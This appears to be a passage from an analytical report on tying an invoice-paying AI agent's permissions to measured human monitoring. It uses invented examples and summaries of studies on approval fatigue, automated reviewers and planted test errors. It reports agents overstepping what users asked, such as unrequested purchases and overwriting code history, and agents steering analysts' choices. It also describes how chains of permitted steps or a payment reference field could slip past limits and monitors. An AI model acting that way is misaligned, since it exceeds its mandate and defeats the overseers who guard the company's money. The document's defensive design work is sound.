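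All the details of the invoice agent are invented. On a normal day it reads the invoice mailbox, drafts 60 payments, releases 40 of them and handles one change to a supplier's bank details. The clerk releases the other 20, each of which exceeds one of the agent's limits. The bank holds each released payment for 30 minutes before sending it. Suppliers notice missing money within two weeks. The agent can pay each supplier at most €20,000 in any seven days.

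| Action | Can the company undo it? | Time until harm | Effect outside the company | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Nothing to undo | No harm by itself | None by itself | None by itself |
| Draft a payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | No harm until release | None | None until release |
| Release a payment | Only within the 30 minutes, or if the recipient returns the money | 30 minutes | The wrong party may receive the money | €10,000 |
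| Change bank details | The record, yes; payments already sent, no | Two working days | A supplier goes unpaid and a fraudster may collect | €40,000 |

The next table gives the widest limits the agent ever has. Weaker supervision can only narrow them.

| Action | Limits | Exit conditions and response |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Invoice mailbox only; English and German | Another language, or an attachment that will not open: the message goes to the clerk |
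| Draft a payment | Registered suppliers with a matching purchase order; any hour; 80 a day | Unknown supplier, no matching order or 80 drafts reached: the invoice waits for the clerk |
| Release a payment | Working days, 9:00 to 17:00; €10,000 each; 50 payments and €100,000 a day; €20,000 per supplier in seven days | A payment that would break a limit, an unavailable supplier register, or bank details changed less than two working days ago: the payment stays a draft |
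| Change bank details | Working days, 9:00 to 17:00; existing suppliers only; two a day | A third request, an account in a different country from the supplier, or a record that someone has edited since the agent read it: the old details stay in force |

Without the daily total, 50 payments of €10,000, each within its limit, could take €500,000 out of the account. The weekly cap keeps the agent from paying a €30,000 invoice in three payments of €10,000. The two-day wait after a change of bank details gives the clerk time to phone the supplier on the old number. Without it, the agent could change the details and pay the new account minutes later.

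The agent has no tool for sending mail, adding suppliers or editing its own limits, and those limits have no emergency exception. Kang and colleagues would let a severe ransomware alert temporarily widen their agent's domain if a fresh security check supports it. That may suit network defence, but with invoices, a forger could trigger such an exception by marking a fake invoice urgent.

The company's separate list of things only a person can check should include whether the goods arrived and whether the person who asked for new bank details works for the supplier.

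### Who should write the limits

ISO gives a car's developer the job of defining the car's domain, which the developer should compare with the needs of users and authorities before deployment. A city council can also write its own version when it buys a transport service. Kang and colleagues instead have the organisation that deploys the agent write the domain and track its versions, while the vendor checks the range in which the product works and discloses its known limits. That division suits the invoice company better, since the vendor of a language model knows nothing about the company's suppliers.

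Within the company, the obvious candidate to write the policy is the person who will supervise the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of this approach in August 2026. The 113 participants, US residents who did not work in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were required by its assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning nobody had asked for them. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

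Yan compared three arrangements. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model let eight actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

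| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Average time spent | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-referral group, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, most required actions went through and participants reported feeling in control.

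The rules explain much of the result. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent tried to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For access to private information, 23 of the 35 participants also chose "ask". A "never" rule would not have blocked any legitimate attempts there, because every attempt that day was overreach, but participants could not have known that in advance.

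This doesn't show that writing rules made people more lenient, because the third group saw prompts only for actions they had put under "ask", so the approval rates aren't directly comparable. Yan also added participants to that group after random assignment had ended, though the gap was slightly larger without them. Overreach also isn't always harmful. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, which many travellers would welcome.

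Members of the public who briefly considered four broad categories also don't represent a finance department well. The experiment is still a good reason not to let the clerk choose "ask" for every action and treat that as a set of limits. An "ask" rule leaves the action within the agent's scope and relies entirely on the clerk's judgement when the prompt appears, so it protects the company only as well as the clerk monitors the agent.

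A better arrangement would have the finance manager set the amounts and recipients, and the IT department set the systems and data. Whoever tested the agent should specify the languages and task types. The clerk should comment on the draft because they know how invoices go wrong. Final approval should come from someone whose performance doesn't depend on how many invoices the agent clears.

### Can anyone list a language agent's domain?

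To write an ODD, somebody must be able to state the conditions in advance. But the company uses a language model because invoices and emails vary so much. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the general point that engineers mostly use machine learning where they cannot specify the domain well. If the company could list everything the agent might meet, it could probably have written an ordinary program instead.

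The objection is right that nobody can list every email a supplier might send, but it is much weaker when applied to the agent's actions. Every payment has a payee, an amount, an account and a time, and the company can limit all four whatever the email says. The same paper makes a similar distinction for aircraft and vehicles, where engineers can set limits on position, speed and weather even if they can't describe every image the camera might see.

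Carmakers have no full list either, so ISO wants cars to have a fallback. ASAM requires whoever defines the domain to mark every attribute on an agreed list as inside or outside it, although the list can never be exhaustive.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks that test agents' safety or security and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirements. The rest all tested agents built for a single domain, such as airline bookings. In three benchmarks with written rules, conventional software could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly always with simple checks. The enforceable share would probably be lower for a typical agent, since these three benchmarks came from the minority whose designers had managed to write verifiable rules.

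For general-purpose agents, the objection mostly stands. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hazards of a system with a specific function follow from that function and the place where people use it. A general system has no specific function or setting from which to identify hazards. If an agent has a command line, the single permitted operation "run this command" covers almost anything a computer can do, so listing it restricts almost nothing. The solution is to remove tools until the list limits what the agent can do. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* describes the same tradeoff in transport, where driverless metro trains already run because their environment is so restricted.

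Even a narrow domain can go out of date. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* acknowledges that a check that the system is inside its domain may become unreliable as conditions drift from those the designers certified. For example, a new kind of forged invoice could have a familiar supplier, a plausible amount and a matching order number, and so pass every check in the table.

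### What each kind of list leaves uncovered

A list of allowed actions is easy to check, but it doesn't prevent the misuse of an allowed action, such as a €9,000 payment to a real supplier for goods that never arrived. The list also needs a rule for actions it doesn't include. In Yan's experiment, five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. These were harmless tasks like correcting a calendar entry, but under the same default the agent could use a newly installed payment tool without restriction.

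A list of forbidden outcomes, such as "never disclose our prices", is closer to what the company cares about and applies however the agent causes them. But software has to predict which tool calls lead to those outcomes. Yan also built a classifier that uses a language model to read each tool's description and label the tool by its consequences. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category. The list is also limited to outcomes somebody has thought of.

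Refusal by default blocks any action that isn't on the list. This delays some legitimate work, such as an invoice in a new currency, and staff who see many refusals will press for broad exceptions. It also doesn't prevent the €9,000 payment, which the list allows. For the invoice agent, the best choice is still a list of allowed actions with refusal by default, backed by a few forbidden outcomes that software can count, such as a daily total above a set limit.

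That combination still misses harm from a chain of permitted steps. Suppose a forged email asks for a change to a supplier's bank details. The agent makes the change, waits the required two days, receives a false invoice for €9,500 that quotes a real order, drafts the payment and releases it. No step breaks a limit. The agent could also leak information in fewer steps by copying part of a confidential price list from the mailbox into the reference field of a €5 payment to an outsider, even though it has no tool for sending mail.

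The company can close both routes by allowing only an invoice number in the reference field and by treating any payment to a recently changed account as a separate action that the clerk must release. Hong and colleagues mention several systems that restrict the order in which an agent may call its tools. But each of these rules blocks only a sequence that somebody foresaw. Just four actions can form 4⁵ = 1,024 different five-step sequences, before counting different suppliers and amounts.

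The clerk therefore has to catch the chains of actions that no rule covers, and will often see only the last step. A payment of €9,500 to a known supplier looks ordinary on an approval screen unless the screen also shows that the supplier's account number changed two days ago.

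## Measuring how well people monitor an agent

The company relies on the clerk who supervises the invoice agent to stop any harmful payment that the written limits allow. To match the agent's permissions to the strength of that monitoring, the company has to know how often the clerk would stop such a payment. It can't learn this from the number of prompts the clerk answers or from the clerk's own impression.

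### The four factors in a catch rate

A supervisor can fail at four points. The harmful action may never appear on the screen. The supervisor may see it and notice nothing odd, or notice something odd and wrongly decide that it is fine. Or they may reach the right verdict too late. The catch rate is therefore a product:

catch rate = *s* × *n* × *j* × *t*

- *s* is the share of harmful actions that the supervisor sees.
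- *n* is the chance of noticing that an action they see may be harmful.
- *j* is the chance of judging it correctly once they have noticed it.
- *t* is the chance of stopping it in time once they have judged it correctly.

Suppose a manager supervises an agent that answers customers' emails (all the numbers are invented). She sees 80% of the harmful messages, because a rule sends some kinds of reply without showing them to her. She notices 70% of the ones she sees and judges 90% of those correctly. The mail system holds every message for 15 minutes, and she needs five minutes to read and cancel one, so she has to start within ten minutes of its arrival. She checks the queue every 20 minutes, so the chance that she starts in time on a message that arrives at a random moment is 10/20, or 50%. Her catch rate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.252, or about a quarter of the harmful messages, although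 each of the first three factors is at least 70%.

More generally, if an action takes *D* minutes to cause harm, and the supervisor checks every *T* minutes and needs *r* minutes to respond, then *t* = (*D* − *r*)/*T*, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. If the mail system held messages for 25 minutes, the manager's catch rate would double to about 50%, even if she paid no closer attention. If it held them for only five, *t* and the whole product would be zero, however carefully she checked.

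At an approval prompt, the action waits for the person, so *t* is 1. When a reviewer reads the log the next day, *t* is 0 for any action that has already become final. The invoice clerk therefore has one catch rate for payments, which the bank sends after 30 minutes, and another for changed bank details, which do no harm for two working days. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents can work too fast and at too large a scale for people to oversee in real time, and that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible.

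What the supervisor sees depends on the stage at which the company has them review the agent's work. Zhu and Cai point out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of the calls that carry it out. For that kind of error, *s* is zero. Showing the supervisor every call can raise *s* but lower *n*, because a person who has to check hundreds of routine calls will look at each less closely.

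### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) includes a controlled study of people responding to approval prompts. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a language model that checks the agent's tool calls before they run and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

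The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Every tester saw the command and the prompt waited for an answer, so *s* and *t* were both 1. The 13.6% therefore measures only noticing and judging, which the study doesn't separate.

Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed about the same.

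The task should have been easier than real supervision, because the command was clearly dangerous and people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. But the testers were probably careless for other reasons. They had no code of their own to lose, and someone paid to finish a session has little reason to stop and read. The result is weak evidence of how well a professional would guard a system they are responsible for.

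The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so Anthropic compared different people rather than measuring how any one person changed over the session. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts and also read less, which would produce some of the decline even if nobody tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared.

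Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. It published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and it benefits if customers let its agent run for longer. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though modest bias could not explain a gap as large as 13.6% to 89%. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of dangerous commands.

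### What people approve in ordinary use

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove inattention. A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read some of what the agent shows them, but perhaps not the individual commands.

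Users never see a prompt for many commands. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. In those sessions, *s* was zero at the prompt, and the user could intervene only by watching the agent work.

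Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that as users gain experience, they turn on full automatic approval in more sessions and also interrupt the agent more often. It also found that when other companies' software used Anthropic's API, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

A user who watches an agent instead of approving its actions also depends more on reacting quickly. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Someone who starts one of these long turns and comes back at the end is reviewing finished work, even if they intended to monitor it as it ran.

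These figures cover one company's products from late 2025 to early 2026, and Claude itself classified the tasks. They also predate a change to Claude Code's default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans start in auto mode, rather than asking before every action, unless the user has chosen otherwise.

Developers' accounts are consistent with the logs. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people seldom volunteer that they have stopped paying attention.

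### Noticing a problem and judging it

People can also study an agent's flawed work at length and still approve it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

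In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%). After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks (51%) in the second round. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Knowledge of the work helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer choosing a supervisor for an invoice agent should probably look for someone who knows invoices.

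Other errors arise because the agent argues for its choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 analysts worked through a realistic data set with an AI coding agent. At each of four decisions, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, picked by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

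Both options were defensible, so none of those choices was a mistake and the trial doesn't measure a catch rate. But the analysts couldn't know that the agent's preference was arbitrary, and a clerk who reads the agent's case for a supplier's new account number is in a similar position. If the case is persuasive and wrong, *j* will fall even when the clerk reads every word.

### Why monitoring deteriorates

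In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Researchers call this loss of vigilance, and it lowers *n*. It affects people who are trying to pay attention, so telling a clerk to concentrate will not prevent it.

Complacency is a different problem, in which people check an automated system less because it has been reliable. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor automated engine gauges while doing other flight tasks. Participants missed far more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did well when monitoring was their only task. The conditions that produced complacency also apply to the invoice clerk, who has other work to do and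 monitors an agent that is right nearly every time.

People miss errors through complacency and lapses in vigilance, and they also misjudge errors they do notice. Bainbridge's irony of automation explains these misjudgments. The operator is out of practice but has to handle the unusual cases, which need the most skill. A clerk who has not entered an invoice by hand for a year may not remember what a normal one from a given supplier looks like. They will also need longer to work out what is going on, which reduces *t*.

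In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to agents and conclude that overseeing them erodes the abilities needed to do it. People who delegate a task have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a claim, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as taking fluent writing as a sign of accuracy or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, a tired overseer's approvals will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and those summaries will make the next overseer's job harder.

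They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The participants who improved from 28% to 51% in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did so after one round of feedback, though it isn't clear whether the improvement would have lasted a month.

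Much of the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from other forms of automation or other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The tester study measured people only once, so it can't show whether using agents made them worse. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects than people who rarely did, but with a sample of 36, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. There is much stronger evidence that attention lapses during a shift than that ability declines over years. Companies need different remedies for the two problems, because a break may restore attention but won't restore skill.

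### A simulated reviewer who tires

If attention runs out, asking a person to check more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer, whose reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

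*C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* reviews, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable after 45 reviews and reaches the floor after 65.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. If the guard refers too few, dangerous actions run without anyone looking. If it refers too many, the reviewer is exhausted by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The best setting lies in between:

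| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to any real reviewer, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the curve. The invoice company therefore can't use the numbers in the table to decide how many payments its clerk should check. Turan was also the only person to label the dangerous actions, and three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately about which ones needed approval.

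Results from Anthropic's testers suggest that the curve is too optimistic. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while the testers started at about 17% and fell to about 5%. The figures come from different tasks, but they at least show that nobody should assume a fresh reviewer is perfect.

In Yan's experiment, participants who saw only the actions that a model referred to them blocked no more overreach than those who had to approve every action. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't contradict Turan's simulation, but it suggests that fewer prompts help only where fatigue is the problem.

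The simulation also leaves out an option that a binding link provides, which is to make actions wait. Turan's guard can only run an action or refer it, so every action it doesn't refer to the tired reviewer runs unchecked. At the invoice company, when the clerk reaches the limit of what they can check well, the remaining payments can stay in draft until someone fresh can check them. This delays those payments, but it removes the trade-off between overloading the reviewer and letting dangerous actions through.

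### Should an automated reviewer count?

An automated reviewer can work around the clock without tiring, and in Anthropic's test it caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. If automated review counted towards monitoring strength, the invoice agent might keep some of its permissions overnight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists AI-assisted oversight as one legitimate form of human oversight, on the grounds that people cannot approve every step of a long task.

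An automated reviewer's errors need measuring as carefully as a human's. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what an employee wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

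In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The drawbacks of each fix Anthropic tried outweighed its benefits.

The reviewer doesn't see everything either. Edits to files inside the project folder skip review because developers can check and reverse them later. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and finds that the reviewer performs better without them. A company could protect its clerk in a similar way by showing the clerk the original invoice and payment details before the agent's reasons for paying. Because its view is restricted, the reviewer can't always tell whether the agent looked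 up a detail or made it up.

A reviewer and an agent built on similar models may also make the same mistakes. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, tested five model configurations in both roles. Each configuration attempted about 450 harmful tasks as an agent. The researchers also showed each configuration the agent's view and asked whether to stop or proceed. One configuration did the harm in 93% of the tasks it would have allowed as a reviewer, but in only 48% of those it would have stopped.

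Even a copy of the agent's own model can be a useful reviewer. In the study, it would have stopped between 53% and 88% of the harmful tasks that the agent went on to carry out. But in every configuration, that share was five to nine percentage points lower than the reviewer's success rate on harmful tasks in general. A company that tests its reviewer on a standard set of bad actions will therefore overestimate how well it catches the agent's own bad actions.

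People and automated reviewers can also miss the same things. If two reviewers with catch rates *a* and *b* made independent errors, together they would catch a fraction 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers' errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught six. A person and the reviewer working together would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the 937 that the reviewer stopped alone. They might have done worse in practice, because the testers didn't know about the automated reviewer, and people who do know may leave the checking to it.

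In that test, the person added almost nothing, but every command was obviously dangerous, whereas the invoice agent's worst errors look like ordinary payments. An automated reviewer that sees only the invoice and the order can't tell whether the goods arrived at the warehouse or whether a supplier really changed banks, which the clerk has to confirm by phone. Only the manager who asked for a payment knows whether they meant this one, and Anthropic's reviewer got that question wrong most often. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

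An automated reviewer should therefore count only for the kinds of action and error on which the company has tested it against its own agent. It should not count at all for errors that depend on facts outside the records. The company should measure the combined catch rate of the reviewer and the clerk directly instead of calculating it from their separate scores. Anthropic's 89% figure comes from programming commands, so the invoice company can't use it for payments.

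### Planting errors to measure a supervisor

Real harmful actions are too rare to measure an overseer by, and nobody knows about the ones that everyone missed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest instead putting known mistakes into an agent's output and treating each one the overseer misses as a sign that their judgement has declined. The overseer might then need a break, a change of task or retraining.

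To test the invoice clerk, the finance manager might add a draft payment with one wrong digit in the account number. It would have to look like any other item in the queue, and the payment system would block it whatever the clerk did. The company could then record where the monitoring failed. If the item never appeared on the clerk's screen, the failure belongs to *s*. If it appeared and the clerk passed it without opening the invoice, the failure probably belongs to *n*, and if the clerk opened the invoice and approved it anyway, to *j*. If the clerk rejected it after the bank's deadline, the failure belongs to *t*. The company needs to separate these failures because better training won't help a clerk whose screen leaves out the account number.

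The frequency of planted errors may strongly affect the result. The available studies vary widely. One of them, scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on 409,000 decisions by players of a browser game who approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure.

| Study | Share of items that were harmful | Share people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One command per session | 14% |
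| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent defects | One task in three | 28%, then 51% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | 66% |

The tasks and the people differ too much to isolate the effect of rarity from the table. The players, for instance, knew they were looking for threats. But a clerk who finds a planted error every few invoices will surely be more alert than usual, so the company will overestimate the clerk's normal attention. Planted errors therefore have to be rare, although the few results they produce give only a rough estimate.

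Discovering an error can also make a supervisor more watchful for a while. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and come from a laboratory, but they are a reason to space out planted errors and not tell the clerk about each one immediately. The company will eventually want to give that feedback, because it may be good training, and should then wait for the effect to fade before measuring again.

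The errors also need to vary in difficulty. Players in the browser game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 65% of attempts to run one innocently named script that sent data to an outside address, even though the script's contents were visible just above the prompt. A company that plants only absurd payments won't learn how often the clerk catches less obvious errors. It should record separate catch rates for each kind of error, and for early and late in the shift.

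The measure must also count the good payments a clerk refuses, since a clerk who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100%. In the game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that they could not reliably infer attention from a camera or a heart-rate monitor, though either would be more convenient than planting errors. Participants who found a defect spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8 for those who did not, and typed for a smaller share of that time, presumably because they were reading. Review time may therefore be a useful warning sign between planted errors, but a clerk who learns that the company measures it can leave the window open.

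Planted errors are harder to game, but they are still a form of surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data to judge staff performance. The company should tell the clerk in advance that it plants errors and what it does with the results. If a missed error leads to a reprimand, the clerk's safest response is to refuse anything doubtful. The catch rate will then overstate how well the clerk monitors the agent, and many invoices will go unpaid.

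## Setting the rule that links permissions to monitoring

Once the invoice company has measured how often its clerk stops a harmful payment, it has to decide what catch rate is high enough. A clerk who catches 60% of bad payments may be adequate if the agent makes few mistakes with small sums, but not if it makes many with large ones. The rule therefore has to account for the frequency and cost of the agent's mistakes as well as the catch rate. Most published frameworks for matching an agent's freedom to its risk don't include the full calculation, though they supply useful parts of it.

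### Grids, levels and review intervals

Safin and Balta place agents on a grid with five levels of autonomy and five levels of agency. The autonomy levels are the five user roles, from operator to observer. Agency is what the system can perceive and affect, which is close to action scope:

| Agency level | What the agent can do | Equivalent for invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model only | Work on text that someone gives it | Summarise a pasted invoice |
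| 2. Internal | Use safe local tools with no outside access | Check an invoice's arithmetic |
| 3. Read-only | Read outside sources | Search the mailbox and purchase orders |
| 4. Reversible writes | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Draft a payment |
| 5. Committed writes | Make changes that are costly to undo | Release a payment |

The agency level depends on the action, not on who authorised it. For example, a payment the clerk approved is as hard to recover as one nobody looked at.

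Four example configurations show what different parts of the grid look like:

- In the *baseline*, both dimensions are low. A person pastes in a document and copies out the summary, so the agent saves little work.
- A *supertool* has high agency and low autonomy. It can change official records, but a person triggers every step.
- An *autonomous monitor* has high autonomy but can only read. It might scan new legislation all day and post briefings to an internal dashboard.
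- A *transformative agent* is high on both. It might handle a whole procurement process and write to official records at each step while a person watches. Safin and Balta think this corner offers the most value and is the hardest to reach in practice.

During the day, the invoice agent is near the last corner. Overnight it can only draft, so its agency drops to level 4 while its autonomy stays the same.

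Safin and Balta describe six tactics for moving an agent around the grid. Three change its autonomy. A *checkpoint* always pauses the work at a fixed step, such as before each payment. *Escalation* pauses it only when the agent judges that it should not continue alone. *Multi-agent delegation* gives a second agent a step that a person used to do, which raises autonomy. The other three change agency. *Tool provisioning* adds or removes whole tools. *Tool fencing* leaves a tool in place but limits its targets or values, as the €10,000 ceiling on a payment does. *Write staging* has the agent write to a draft instead of directly to the final record, so that someone can discard a mistake.

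A binding link between permissions and monitoring will rely mostly on the three agency tactics, because software can apply them whatever the model does. Escalation is less reliable, because an agent fooled by a forged invoice may be too confident to escalate.

In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public body used an agent to read incoming documents, choose the responsible department and forward them by email. The original design had an expert confirm each dispatch. As the classifier improved, the expected number of misdirected items fell below the threshold at which constant review seemed warranted, so the designers dropped the checkpoint. Safin and Balta don't give the threshold or explain how to set one, and it can't be derived from their grid because they assume no formal relationship between the axes.

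*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that ExxonMobil uses to authorise agents. Reviewers give each agent a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can do, and an Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, for what the company lets it do. The capability level limits how high the autonomy level can be. At A1 the agent performs single tasks when a person calls it, and at A2 it only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to reverse them or some other mitigation. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving the steps. At A5 it runs an operation under policies that people set beforehand.

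ExxonMobil runs both of the paper's example systems one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4 but stays at A3, because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt dependent data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision but only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

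The procedure depends on the answer to "Is the risk acceptable?", which Zheng and colleagues leave to the company's existing risk questionnaires. They let an organisation lower an agent's level when conditions change, without reassessing its capability, but somebody has to notice the change and make the decision. The levels also don't measure how well the supervisor at A3 supervises.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, offers an actual formula. It estimates how long a system of agents can run before a person has to step in:

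time = (*C* − *q* − *λH*) / *μ*

*C* is the best output quality the system can reach with its present agents and reviewers, and *q* is the lowest quality its owner will accept. *H* measures, in bits, how unpredictable the workflow's routes, tool calls and timing are, and each bit lowers quality by *λ*. The top line is therefore the system's margin, and *μ* is the rate at which that margin shrinks as quality drifts downwards.

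In a reconstructed software workflow, *C* was about 0.86, the required quality *q* was 0.75 and *λH* was about 0.046, which left a margin of 0.064. Quality fell by 0.012 per unit of time, so the system could run for about 5.3 units. If the owner had required a quality of 0.82, the margin would have been negative and no review schedule would have been frequent enough.

Better monitoring raises *C*, so the agent can run longer without intervention. A binding link between permissions and monitoring needs this relationship. But Azevedo assumes that reviewers never tire and catch a fixed share of errors. The formula also treats outputs as either right or wrong, so a mistake that costs €5 counts as much as one that costs €10,000. It assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that quality declines at a steady rate. Azevedo tested the formula on simulations that share these assumptions,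 and even there the predicted times were about 20% too long. The formula might help the invoice company plan how often to review its agent, but not decide which actions to allow.

Azevedo's warning about "masking" is more immediately useful. In the same workflow, one reviewer raised the success rate from 62% to 90%. A manager who saw only the corrected work would think the agent far better than it was, and might remove the reviewer as unnecessary. The invoice company should therefore count the agent's errors before the clerk corrects them.

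### A rule from expected loss

Suppose an agent performs one kind of action *n* times a day. Each action has a probability *p* of being harmful, and a harmful one costs *L* on average. With no supervision, the expected loss is *n*·*p*·*L* a day. If supervision stops a share *d* of the harmful actions in time, the expected loss that remains is

*n*·*p*·*L*·(1 − *d*).

The company permits the action only if this is no more than *T*, the daily loss it will tolerate from that kind of action. Rearranging gives the catch rate that the supervision must reach:

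*d* ≥ 1 − *T*/(*n*·*p*·*L*).

When *n*·*p*·*L* is already below *T*, the right-hand side is negative and the action needs no monitoring.

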